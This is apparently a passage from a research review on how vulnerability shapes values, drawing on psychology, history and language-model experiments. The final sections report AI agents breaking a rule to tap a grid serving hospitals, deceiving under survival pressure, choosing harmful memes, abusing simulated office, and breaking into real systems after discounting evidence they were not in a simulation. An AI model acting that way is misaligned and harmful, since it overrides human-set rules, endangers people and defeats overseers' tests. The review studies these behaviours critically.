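A powerful person, unlike a powerless one, can usually hurt others and ignore their attempts to hurt her. Only the second ability makes her less vulnerable, but most experiments do not separate the two.

Imada's thesis comes close to doing so. In a series of experiments, he put participants into hierarchical groups, where powerful members could exclude others, and had them play economic games. People cooperated more with members who had power over them than with equals or subordinates, and worried more about what those members thought of them. In three further studies, participants treated powerful members of their own group better than outsiders, but treated less powerful members no better than outsiders.

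So much of what looked like loyalty to the group was caution towards people who could throw participants out. An agent that nobody could exclude would presumably lose that part. But these groups existed only for the experiment, so we can't assume the same of a family or a regiment, whose members have had years to become attached to each other. Imada also reports that feeling powerful did not make people care less about their reputation, but this is weak evidence because the exercises meant to make them feel powerful often didn't work.

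Status is respect from other people, who can withdraw it, whereas power over money or jobs can survive their disapproval. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied good deeds that would not improve a person's standing and might damage it. In studies with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would damage their reputation. Among 150 people who divided money anonymously, those who felt they had more power gave more, and those who felt they had more status gave less. In data on 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status were slower to speak up for others.

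The results from the money game and Twitter are correlations, so the studies with roles are better evidence that dependence on other people's respect can get in the way of helping. A junior doctor who relies on her colleagues' good opinion has more reason than a hospital's owner not to report a dangerous surgeon. Some acts that take courage among the vulnerable would be easier, and take less courage, for an agent that did not need anyone's approval.

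Other studies link status to better treatment of others. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which people with more status treated others more fairly and people with more power treated them less fairly. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports that powerful people helped less if they lacked status, in a survey of 78 employees and an experiment with 142 participants. These findings conflict less with those of Hadar and colleagues than they seem to, because Hadar and colleagues deliberately chose cases where helping would not earn respect. Helping usually does earn respect, which gives people who want it a reason to help. *Status facilitates cooperative behaviour in public goods games* supports this explanation, because high status made people more cooperative only when they had little power, and mostly for strategic reasons.

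### Twenty more years

Experiments on time start from the fact that older people spend more of their time with family and close friends, and less with acquaintances. *Future Time Perspective* points out that people's social circles shrink fastest in their thirties and forties, long before failing health or the deaths of friends are common, so neither seems to explain the change.

The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed that people's social goals depend on how much time they think they have left. *Taking time seriously* (1999), which she wrote with colleagues, sets out her socioemotional selectivity theory. The theory divides social goals into those that concern knowledge, such as meeting new people who may turn out to be interesting or useful, and those that concern feeling, such as enjoying an evening with a sister. Because knowledge is useful later and an enjoyable evening is rewarding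 immediately, the theory predicts that people will give priority to knowledge when their future seems open and to feeling when it seems short.

Older people normally have less time left, so testing the theory means separating age from time left. *Limited Time Perspective Increases the Value of Calm* (Jiang, Fung and colleagues, 2016) describes how Fung, Carstensen and Lutz did this in 1999 with imagined scenarios. Without a scenario, older people were more likely than younger people to prefer familiar companions. When older people imagined having 20 more years in fairly good health, their preference fell to the level of the young. When younger people imagined emigrating to another city within weeks, theirs rose to the level of the old.

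Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address*, a report of a lecture by Carstensen, describes a similar experiment with advertisements. One camera slogan promised to "Capture the unexplored world" and another to "Capture those special moments". Older people preferred products with more emotional slogans, like the second, and remembered them better. After they imagined a medical advance that would give them 20 extra years, their preferences no longer differed from those of young people.

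If these results are right, the special place of close companions in old age depends causally on mortality. The dependence is limited, though, because the older people who imagined more time still cared about their families and only ranked them as younger people do. We would expect this on Ferrero's account, in which limits make us set priorities among things we already care about. The experiments also provide little evidence about Scheffler's claim that an endless life would leave us without values, since twenty extra years give a woman of 75 the horizon of a woman of 55, which is still finite.

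The scenarios are also not equally convincing. The medical advance changes little except how much time people have. Emigration also separates people from their friends, which gives them an obvious reason to see those friends now, however long they expect to live. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* describes two experiments, one with 101 younger adults and one with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Limited time again made people favour close companions over knowledgeable ones, but not when their self-control was depleted. The shift may therefore not be a change in values, since a person's values should not normally depend on how tired they are.

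### Calm, excitement and bucket lists

Jiang and colleagues studied which feelings people would ideally like to have. These preferences are closer to values than a choice of companion is. They expected people with little time left to live to want calm, which helps them savour the present, and people with plenty of time left to want excitement, which goes with pursuing future goals.

Researchers randomly assigned 258 Hong Kong Chinese aged 18 to 80 to one of two scenarios. One group imagined living 20 years longer than they had expected, in reasonable health. The other imagined moving to a developing country in two weeks, without family or friends. Everyone then rated how often they would ideally feel various emotions, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and chose between calming and stimulating kinds of health care.

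| Measure | Limited time (122 people) | 20 extra years (136 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for calm and similar feelings (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.77 |
| Desire for excitement and similar feelings (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Share of health-care choices that favoured calm | 59% | 51% |
| Sense of having a long future (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.29 |

All the differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but they were small. The gap in the desire for calm was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. One reason may be that imagining more time affects people much less than having it. As the last row shows, being told to imagine two more decades of life lengthened people's sense of their future by barely a quarter of a point compared with the other group.

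Another, simpler explanation is that participants wanted calm because the prospect of moving alone to an unfamiliar country in a fortnight frightened them. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how calm and excited participants actually felt, which partly answers this objection.

Their other evidence, which doesn't involve a frightening scenario, comes from a survey of 299 people in Hong Kong. Those who felt they had less time left wanted calm more, even allowing for age. The researchers then telephoned 106 of them five times a day for a week and found the same pattern in what they wanted from moment to moment. An attitude that shows up in about 33 calls over seven days is arguably a value and not a passing mood. But the survey shows only a correlation, and it found no link between how much time people felt they had left and their desire for excitement.

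*Future Time Perspective* describes experiments by Chu, Grühn and Holland (2018) in which people wrote bucket lists, naming their own goals to reach before they die. The researchers varied how much time people had in mind as they wrote. When thinking about death, both young and old listed more emotionally meaningful goals than goals about gaining knowledge. They also listed more goals about making sense of their lives and fewer about getting ahead. Goals about personal identity made up a very large share of the lists whatever the time horizon, so thinking about time changed only part of the mix. The experiments can't show what an immortal would want, because only someone who expects to die can write a bucket list.

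### Imagining life at 501

*The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* (Tausen, Csordas and Macrae, 2020) examined extensions much longer than twenty years. Participants imagined that medicine had stopped their bodies from ageing and that they would live to a given age. The first study recruited 240 people online and used the ages of 120 and 150. The second used 201 and 501.

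Participants said they could picture these lives vividly, but they felt less connected to their imagined selves than a control group did to theirs. The number of extra years did not affect this, as participants felt no more disconnected at 501 than at 201.

This matters for values that involve looking after oneself. Earlier research found that people who feel little connection to their future selves make decisions for those selves much as they would for somebody else, and are less likely to save for retirement. Someone promised five centuries of life might therefore become no more prudent, even though she would have a much longer future to plan for. Greene's immortal, who knows that she will forget everyone she now loves, would have the same difficulty.

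However, the control group imagined the present. Most people feel less connected to themselves at 70 than to themselves today, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of an unnaturally long life from that of ordinary distance in time. In a third study, which asked people to imagine an average day at age 180, members of a community that supports life extension felt as connected to their future selves as usual. They may have got used to the idea by thinking about it, or the community may have attracted people who already felt close to their distant future selves.

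### Reminders of death

Psychologists have also done the opposite, by making people think about dying. Terror management theory holds that knowing we will die would terrify us if we lacked beliefs that give our lives lasting meaning, such as a religion or national pride. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend those beliefs. If the theory is right, mortality is a cause of patriotism and similar loyalties, and an immortal would have less use for them.

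In a 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or something harmless such as watching television. They then read one essay praising the United States and another criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Hundreds of similar studies followed, and in a 2010 meta-analysis, Burke and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology.

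Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. It mainly tested whether a replication works better when the original researchers help to design it, so some laboratories used a procedure developed with them and others designed their own. Neither procedure reproduced the effect, and the overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The results therefore couldn't show whether the original researchers' help matters, but they did rule out an effect close to the size reported in the published literature. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalysed the data under many different assumptions, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

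Some psychologists still believe in the mortality salience effect, including a long-standing critic of the theory who says his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times. But the newer evidence is mostly against it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, in which reminders of death did not have the predicted effects on patriotism or prosocial attitudes.

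In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that exercises meant to remind people of death do bring it to mind, especially if the researchers check straight away. People think about death for a while, but their values apparently don't change.

Those values may still depend on mortality. These experiments compare people who have just thought about death with people who haven't, but everyone in both groups knows they will die. A student who writes about television knows it as well as one who writes about her own funeral. Even a large effect would therefore have been weak evidence about someone who had never had to think about death.

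## Societies whose values outlasted the hardship behind them

Most experiments on power and time last an hour or so at most. With historical evidence, researchers can follow a value for centuries and check whether people still hold it after the need or danger that made it useful has gone. But these hardships were not assigned at random, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

### Growing up poor in countries that became rich

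The political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested in 1971 that prosperity was changing the priorities of whole generations (*The Silent Revolution in Europe*). His theory combines two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about their most pressing needs, so hungry people put food and safety first, while secure people give more weight to belonging, esteem and self-expression. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in.

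In *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, Inglehart (2007) argues that the effect of scarcity on values must be considered together with the effect of upbringing, because people's basic values change relatively little once they are adults. A man who went hungry as a boy would therefore be expected to put security first even after becoming rich, but his daughter, who grew up without hardship, would not. Brännlund and colleagues suggested something similar about lottery winners, whose moral views hardly changed after they won.

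In the short version of Inglehart's survey, people choose the two most important of four goals for their country. "Materialists" choose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, while "post-materialists" choose free speech and giving people more say in government. Inglehart's *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* reports that, in surveys of six West European countries at the start of that period, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older. Among those born after the Second World War, post-materialists were slightly more numerous.

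One survey can't show whether the young differed because of their upbringing or because they were young. Inglehart later concluded that the change was generational, based on cohort data, comparisons of rich and poor countries, and 35 years of trends.

The main criticism is that his measure picks up something other than lasting values. One of the four goals is fighting rising prices, which people may choose simply because prices are rising. *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (Duch and Taylor, 1993) found that economic security in people's youth had no significant effect on their later answers. The state of the economy at the time of the interview did affect them, and education explained why younger people scored higher. Inflation can't fully explain the trend towards post-materialism, which remains in eight West European countries after allowing for inflation and unemployment, but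 this result doesn't address the finding about education.

Tormos found in *El cambio de valores intracohorte en Europa occidental* that people's values also kept changing in adulthood, and he linked this to Europe's growing prosperity. If he is right, the priority people give to security depends partly on how insecure they are now and can weaken within one lifetime. In Inglehart's account, a priority formed by early hardship mostly lasts for life.

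### Honour after the herds had gone

A herder can lose everything he owns in a night, because animals are easier to steal than a farmer's land. Where there is no sheriff to call, a reputation for fighting over small insults helps him deter thieves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders from the fringes of Britain brought this culture of honour to the American South. In The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett says white southern men have inherited it and still feel insults intensely.

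In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested this on white male University of Michigan students who had grown up in the North or the South. In three experiments, an actor bumped into a student and swore at him. The insult had relatively little effect on northerners. According to the Institute for Social Research, southerners showed more signs of anger and had higher levels of testosterone and cortisol, a stress hormone.

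These students had no herds to protect, but northerners and southerners differ in many ways besides their ancestors' livelihoods. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticizes a textbook account of this research for giving regional differences in homicide without saying how many killings follow insults or flirting, the kind the theory is about.

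Southerners may also defend their honour today because of how other people would judge them. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States letters supposedly from a job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Southern and western companies sent more understanding replies than northern ones. A man who lives among people with such attitudes may fight to keep their respect, even when cattle theft is no longer a threat.

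Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, asked where the culture of honour lasted. She studied the Scots-Irish, mostly Ulster Protestants who arrived in large numbers in the eighteenth century, and grouped them with settlers from Scotland. In 147 counties, she compared the combined group's share of the population in the 1790 census with homicide rates between 2000 and 2007. Across all the counties, she found no significant relationship after adjusting for other differences.

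In the Deep South, however, each extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers in 1790 was associated with a 25% higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or 18% higher when comparing counties within the same state. These settlers made up only about 3% of the population there, so one percentage point is a large difference. The typical killing involved people who knew each other but were not close relatives, as one would expect if men were defending their reputations.

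Grosjean thinks the explanation is weak law. She measured the quality of early institutions by the number of newspapers per head and by how long ago each county had been founded, since a county needed formal incorporation to have courts and a jail. The link with homicide appeared only where institutions had been weak. It has weakened as southern institutions have caught up with northern ones. It was much stronger at the beginning of the twentieth century and has declined steadily since the early 1980s. Older southerners of Scots-Irish descent also hold the values of honour more strongly than younger ones.

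So the culture of honour seems to have lasted where some of the reasons for it remained, and then to have outlived those reasons for a time while weakening. The change also replaced one vulnerability with another, because men who no longer need to frighten thieves now depend on the police.

The historical explanation for this is less certain than it may appear from the numbers. The Deep South part of the sample has only about 39 counties. Grosjean calculates that unmeasured differences between counties would have to matter about three times as much as the measured ones to fully explain the result, but she can't rule that out. She also notes that earlier researchers had struggled to find a robust link between homicide and herding conditions or particular groups of settlers.

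The historian Randolph Roth's work supports one part of the theory but casts doubt on another. His data, which Grosjean uses, show that the Scots-Irish were less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800 but 18% of those who committed homicide. Yet according to Knowledge's encyclopedia entry *Culture of honor (Southern United States)*, Roth also found that homicide was extremely rare in the mountain South by the early nineteenth century and soared across the country from the late 1840s. If settlers had passed down a habit of violence without a break, it is hard to see why homicide was so rare there for decades.

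### The plough and women's work

Some of these values originally made sense because of how people produced food. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1970 that ploughing gave men an advantage in farming because controlling a plough and the animal pulling it takes upper-body strength. Ploughing is also hard to combine with looking after small children, whereas hoeing is easier to interrupt and less dangerous for a child nearby. In societies that used the plough, men therefore worked in the fields and women at home, and people came to believe that women belonged at home.

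Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether the belief outlasted plough farming. They matched records of how 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally farmed with maps of where their descendants live now. The estimates imply that the share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 would be 14.9 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in a country where nobody does. The worldwide average was 51%. After adjusting for income, the difference is 12.4 points.

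The causation might run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used which cereals suited each society's soil and climate, since attitudes to women can't change that. Wheat, barley and rye require farmers to prepare large areas quickly, which makes a plough very useful, whereas sorghum and millet do not. The researchers got similar results when they used only the differences in plough use that crop suitability predicted.

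A country's laws and industries could also keep women at home even if nobody still believed they belonged there. To separate values from these outside conditions, Alesina and colleagues studied immigrants' children who had grown up in Europe or the United States. Among people raised in the same country, those whose ancestors used the plough had less egalitarian views about gender, and the women were less likely to work. Relatives may still have pressured them, so the study doesn't show that the belief would last without encouragement.

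This belief also shows that a value can outlast the reason for it without being worth keeping. The belief can also change. Although Europeans ploughed for centuries, European women are now more likely than average to work outside the home, largely because of changes since 1950.

### When inherited values are worth keeping

Some values disappear quickly. The Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century abandoned their traditional values and took up slavery and privateering. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) mention them in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, which examines why some societies hold on to their traditions and others let them go.

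According to an argument from evolutionary anthropology, our grandparents' customs contain useful information if our circumstances resemble theirs, but if circumstances keep changing, we do better to work things out for ourselves.

In the model, each generation lives in one of two environments, and each environment rewards a different action. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which the two environments are equally likely. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else gives up κ, which is smaller than β, to find out which action is right, and so earns β − κ.

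A traditionalist can rely on what she copies if it goes back to someone who worked out the right action and there has been no shock since. If *x* is the share of traditionalists, their average payoff is

β(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ) / (1 − *x*(1 − Δ)).

This falls as *x* rises, because traditionalists increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. People with higher payoffs have more children, so the population settles where both types do equally well:

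*x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

If Δ is at least κ/β, nobody follows tradition. The table shows what happens if β is 10 and κ is 4. The last column is for a case where everyone has been taking the same action, a shock makes it the wrong one, and no more shocks follow.

| Chance of a shock in each generation | Share of traditionalists | Generations until most people take the new action |
|---|---|---|
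| 10% | 83% | 4 |
| 20% | 63% | 2 |
| 30% | 36% | 1 |
| 40% or more | 0% | 1 |

If a generation lasts 20 years, about 80 years pass before most members of the most traditional of these populations give up a custom that harms them the whole time.

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn used tree rings, ice cores and similar records to estimate how much the climate varied across 70 generations, from the year 500 to 1900. Across 74 countries, people whose ancestors had lived in less stable climates thought tradition less important. An increase of one standard deviation in instability went with a fall of 0.20 points on a six-point scale. The difference was only about 0.08 points between ethnic groups in the same country, so some of the larger figure may reflect other differences between countries.

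Customs also lasted longer where the ancestral climate had been stable. In the country with the most stable climate, each extra percentage point of women's labour force participation in 1970 predicted another 0.66 points in 2012. The 1970 rate had no predictive value in the country with the least stable climate. About 32% of married daughters of immigrants to the United States had a husband from the same country of origin, and one standard deviation more instability in the ancestral climate lowered that share by 4.4 percentage points.

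Economists have since disputed the results for individuals. In a replication with the same title as the original, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the published descriptions with the computer code and found 26 mistakes. After they corrected the ones they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. The results for marriage hardly changed, but several of the results for speaking an ancestral language at home did.

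Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, defending their results and objecting that some of the corrections wrongly left out everyone in rural America. They conceded that their estimates for Indigenous Americans weaken considerably without rural residents, who make up most of that sample. Their most direct test of whether parents pass on a language holds up better. In Bertoli and colleagues' corrected figures for immigrant families, an unstable ancestral climate still weakens the link between parents' and children's languages. The replication left the comparisons between countries largely unexamined.

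### One long life instead of many short ones

All these studies are open to confounding. Neighbouring peoples share religions, trade routes and wars as well as ploughs and weather, so 74 countries are not 74 independent tests. Researchers who look for the ancient roots of present attitudes are also studying only those that survived, so they can't tell how many others died out.

The model also may not fully apply to values that people hold for their own sake, because it treats a tradition as an easy way to learn what works. If Allport was right that motives can become independent of their origins, someone might keep such a value even after learning that circumstances had changed.

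For people who use tradition as a guide, becoming invulnerable would be a very large shock. Much of what earlier generations learned about coping with danger would no longer apply. According to the model, the people slowest to notice would be those whose ancestors lived in the most stable conditions.

Another difference between a society and a single long-lived agent is that a society's members are replaced. People in the model choose an action only once, at birth, so a society changes only when people die and their children make their own choices. In Inglehart's theory, similarly, values change as people who grew up secure gradually replace people who grew up poor. On both accounts, mortality helps societies lose values they no longer need. If a generation raised in a famine became immortal and had no children, it might always put food first.

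Tormos's evidence that adults' values keep changing makes this less likely. But over the decades he studied, those adults also grew older and lived among younger people with different priorities. An immortal with no younger generation around it would have to change its values without that influence.

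## Language models under scarcity, threat and authority

Historians have to wait generations for a hardship to pass, but researchers can end a language model's hardship by rewriting a few lines of a prompt. They can also put identical copies of a model in conditions of plenty and scarcity. But the hardship is fictional, and a model that runs out of food in a simulation loses nothing outside it. These experiments therefore show how a model acts when a prompt describes it as needy or secure.

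### Electricity reserved for humans

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of the same model into a 13-turn game. Each copy controls an agent that uses 1 unit of power per turn and drops out when it has none left. An agent can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, give power to another agent, or take 10 units from a grid. The researchers warn in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it is forbidden because it "directly harms humans".

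When power is scarce, all four agents can last the whole game if each takes just 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, every agent starts with enough power to last the game without taking any.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 games with 11 models and found three types of behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, even when its agents were running out of power. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it often in every condition. Models of the third type broke the rule more when power was scarce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill went from 18 taps per game when power was plentiful to 21 when it was scarce. Qwen also fits this type, since it went from 19.7 taps to 31.3. Only five of the 11 models behaved significantly differently when the supply of power changed.

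The researchers found no model that shared when supplies were plentiful but stopped when they ran short. Agents almost never gave each other power in any condition, so scarcity could hardly reduce cooperation, but it did increase rule-breaking. Agents that obeyed the rule survived scarcity only about half the time, although sharing could have saved them all.

Need can't explain most of what Qwen's agents did. Four agents together use 52 units in a full game, while 19.7 taps bring in 197 units. The agents took these units when they already had enough, so they look more like Allport's miser than like someone stealing bread out of hunger. They may also have treated the power meter as a score to raise.

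Mohammadi and Yavari then tried two ways of restraining Qwen and Gemini. The first added moral and emotional instructions to the prompt. The second kept running scores of "guilt", which rose whenever an agent tapped the grid, and "satisfaction", which rose when it helped or joined the others. Once a score was high enough, the agent's prompt described the feeling to it. The table shows the share of turns in which agents tapped the grid.

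| Model and restraint | Plenty | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no restraint | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, moral instructions | 3% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, simulated guilt and satisfaction | 7% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no restraint | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, moral instructions | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simulated guilt and satisfaction | 9% | 16% |

With moral instructions, Qwen almost always left the grid alone when resources were plentiful, but tapped it on two in five turns when they were scarce. Some of the instructed agents planned to break the rule first and make amends later. Qwen's good conduct in plenty would therefore have been a poor predictor of how it acted in scarcity. The result is fairly encouraging for an agent that would never be in need again, since it would lose nothing by obeying the rule. But the result comes from only two models, and without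 the instructions both often tapped the grid even when resources were plentiful.

### Hunger, competition and elimination

In *Survival Games* by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a robot and two humans live in an isolated town with 15 units of food each and no more on the way. Anyone who goes a day without eating dies. The researchers used different models to control the robot and GPT-4o to control the humans, and ran each setting three times.

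The robot averaged 4.33 ethical violations, such as deception, per run when DeepSeek-R1 controlled it. The average was 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.33 for o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo committed none. Prompts designed to break down a model's restraints made even the OpenAI models behave worse, and prompts that encouraged cooperation reduced violations.

Three runs are very few and, more seriously, the robots mostly starved while they still had food. GPT-4o's robot survived two days on average and died with 12 of its 15 units uneaten. A model that doesn't use its robot's food may refrain from stealing because it fails to track the robot's hunger. DeepSeek-R1, the worst offender, also kept its robot alive the longest. The results therefore don't show whether the models that stole less were more scrupulous or less competent. The experiment also had no condition in which food was plentiful.

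*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a framework called MoralSim to vary the threat and the moral setting separately. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a shared pool, against opponents that always cooperated or always cheated. Some versions of the games had no moral content. In others, the selfish choice meant breaking a contract, polluting or violating people's privacy. For example, two rival AI companies decide whether to train on private data, and a company that does so alone wins 75% of the new users. In half of the set-ups, the game ended early if an agent's payoff fell below a minimum.

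All nine models behaved less morally when they risked elimination. But the researchers estimated that this threat was less useful than the type of game for predicting a model's choices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threat accounted for 14% of the predictive power, compared with 28% for the type of game and 37% for the opponent's behaviour. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the threat made no detectable contribution.

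The moral setting could make a large difference. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral games and 68% of the time in the moral ones. In rounds where its survival was at stake, it always earned enough to continue in the neutral games, but only 54% of the time in the moral ones. It often kept to the moral option when that meant elimination, as we would expect of an agent that valued honesty or privacy for its own sake. However, the prompts gave the agents no explicit goals, so GPT-4o may not have treated elimination as a loss.

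These experiments used models that are now old. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November 2026, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents choose internet memes to post in online communities and earn "karma" from other users' votes. Some of the memes contain slurs, mock disabled people or present lies as fact, and the agents' prompt includes a warning that moderators may remove harmful posts. In the high-pressure version, an agent has to reach a target to stay in the market.

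All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30% to 44%. The increase began in the first round, before the models had lost anything. Choosing harmful memes didn't help them, because those memes earned less on average than the good alternatives once removals were counted.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size in any one model. Sakib and colleagues report using 98 events, but GPT-5.1's published rate of 39.13% matches 9 choices out of 23 and no whole number of choices out of 98. The figures for single models may therefore rest on a couple of dozen choices each. The researchers also found that agents were more likely to choose a harmful meme after moderators removed a post (63%) than after a round without a removal (35%), and concluded that punishment doesn't deter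 them. But moderators mostly remove harmful posts, so the agents they punish are largely the ones that choose harmful memes anyway.

### Taking the threat away

Most of these comparisons add a threat to an ordinary prompt. They show that danger can make a model's conduct worse, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of safety, because an ordinary prompt contains no assurance that the model is safe. Only the conditions with plentiful resources come close to removing a vulnerability, and even there the agent has a power meter that could in principle reach zero.

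Sakib and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* includes one test that removes the agent's own stake. Three models faced the same events as before, but this time they advised a client. They mentioned the harm in their reasoning 12.6 percentage points more often than they had as investors, but they also recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. Concern for their own survival therefore does not fully explain the harmful choices. A threat in a prompt may work partly by suggesting that results matter more than scruples, and a client's interests could suggest the same.

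*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, or 35 for the group, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings is permanently eliminated. The amount the lake can sustainably supply ranges from 50 units a round in the easy version to 28 in the fatal version. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and a law may expel a member. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

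When fish were plentiful, the share of games that reached the end without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it, though the difference could be chance after allowing for the number of comparisons. In the fatal version, lawmaking raised the share only from 0 to 2.5%, or one game out of 40. In that game, an agent proposed a law expelling four of the five members, including itself, and three of those four voted for it.

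Rehm also tested self-sacrifice directly by keeping one law the same and changing what voters read. The law permanently removed a named agent, who was sometimes the voter.

| Note added to the ballot | Accepted own removal in plenty | Accepted own removal in fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34% |
| Agents have a duty to the community | Within 9 points of the other notes | 91% |
| Agents should act in their own interest | Within 9 points of the other notes | 2.5% |

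When fish were plentiful and leaving would help nobody, hardly any agents agreed to go, whatever the note said. A third agreed without any prompting when scarcity was fatal and leaving could save the others. We would expect this pattern if the justification for self-sacrifice depends on other people's need. The agents may have had the same priorities throughout, with sacrifice serving those priorities only when fish ran short.

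But the agents probably didn't have settled priorities, since one sentence could move them from 2.5% to 91%. The form of the ballot also mattered. When a preview named the agent a law would expel immediately, 8% voted for it, compared with 55% when the same law would expel someone in a later round and the preview named nobody. Most voters understood the delayed law, since two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the expulsion. The ballot didn't reveal who was at risk, so voters accepted it equally often whether they or another agent would be expelled.

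Rehm came closest to removing a vulnerability by starting the fatal version with 100 units in a common treasury. Agents then almost stopped proposing expulsions, and all five survived in 10 of 40 games. The treasury gave them a way to keep everyone alive without deciding who should go, so the result doesn't show that they had become more loyal.

*MicroVerse* (2026) proposes a hypothesis closer to this report's question, that scarcity erodes the moral limits agents set for themselves more than plenty or idleness does. Its 25 characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. So far it has tested scarcity only in a small pilot in which many of the agents died, so the results can't confirm or refute the hypothesis. Sakib's and Rehm's experiments come closest to repeating the 2025 games on newer models, but they use different games, and neither includes the strongest models of late 2026.

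A model may also behave differently when it treats its situation as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. So we can't assume that a model that harms imaginary hospitals would avoid harming real ones, because it might treat those as imaginary too.

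### Agents in office

Authority changes a different vulnerability, which is how much a person depends on other people's agreement. An official who can act alone needs it less than one whose colleagues can check and overrule her. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) gave language models posts in simulated governments, such as the treasury or the parliament. The three forms of government differed in how far they concentrated power and how officials oversaw one another. The paper labels them communist, socialist and US federal, but stresses that they are stylised templates and not models of real countries. In the "socialist" one, officials shared authority and supervised each other collectively.

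The researchers used a separate language model to check 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse of office. Its classifications agreed substantially with human judgments on a sample of 200. The table shows the share of simulations with at least one failure that passed the researchers' threshold.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
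| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed nearly every time. This holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Claude's failure rate varied by 70 percentage points between governments, while the two models never differed by more than 48 points under the same government. But under the "socialist" government, replacing Claude with the 2B version of Qwen raised the failure rate from 10% to 100%, so the conclusion depends heavily on which models are excluded. Judging from the percentages, most cells probably contain only about ten simulations.

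When the researchers removed the political labels and reran GPT-5 mini, they saw the same broad pattern of failures, so the words "communist" and "socialist" probably don't explain it. The two better-behaved models committed much less abuse under shared authority and mutual supervision. Part of their integrity may therefore have depended on other agents being able to check them, in which case an agent that nobody could check would lose that part. Similarly, participants in Imada's experiments cooperated more with group members who could exclude them.

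The simulations can't show that authority corrupts a model, because every agent in them held office and there were no agents without power to compare them with. None of the officials became secure in other respects, so the experiment bears on dependence but not on mortality or scarcity.

### What a model takes its own ending to be

When an agent drops out of one of these games, the model behind it keeps running elsewhere. Whether the model has any reason to treat the agent's exit as a death depends on what it considers itself to be.

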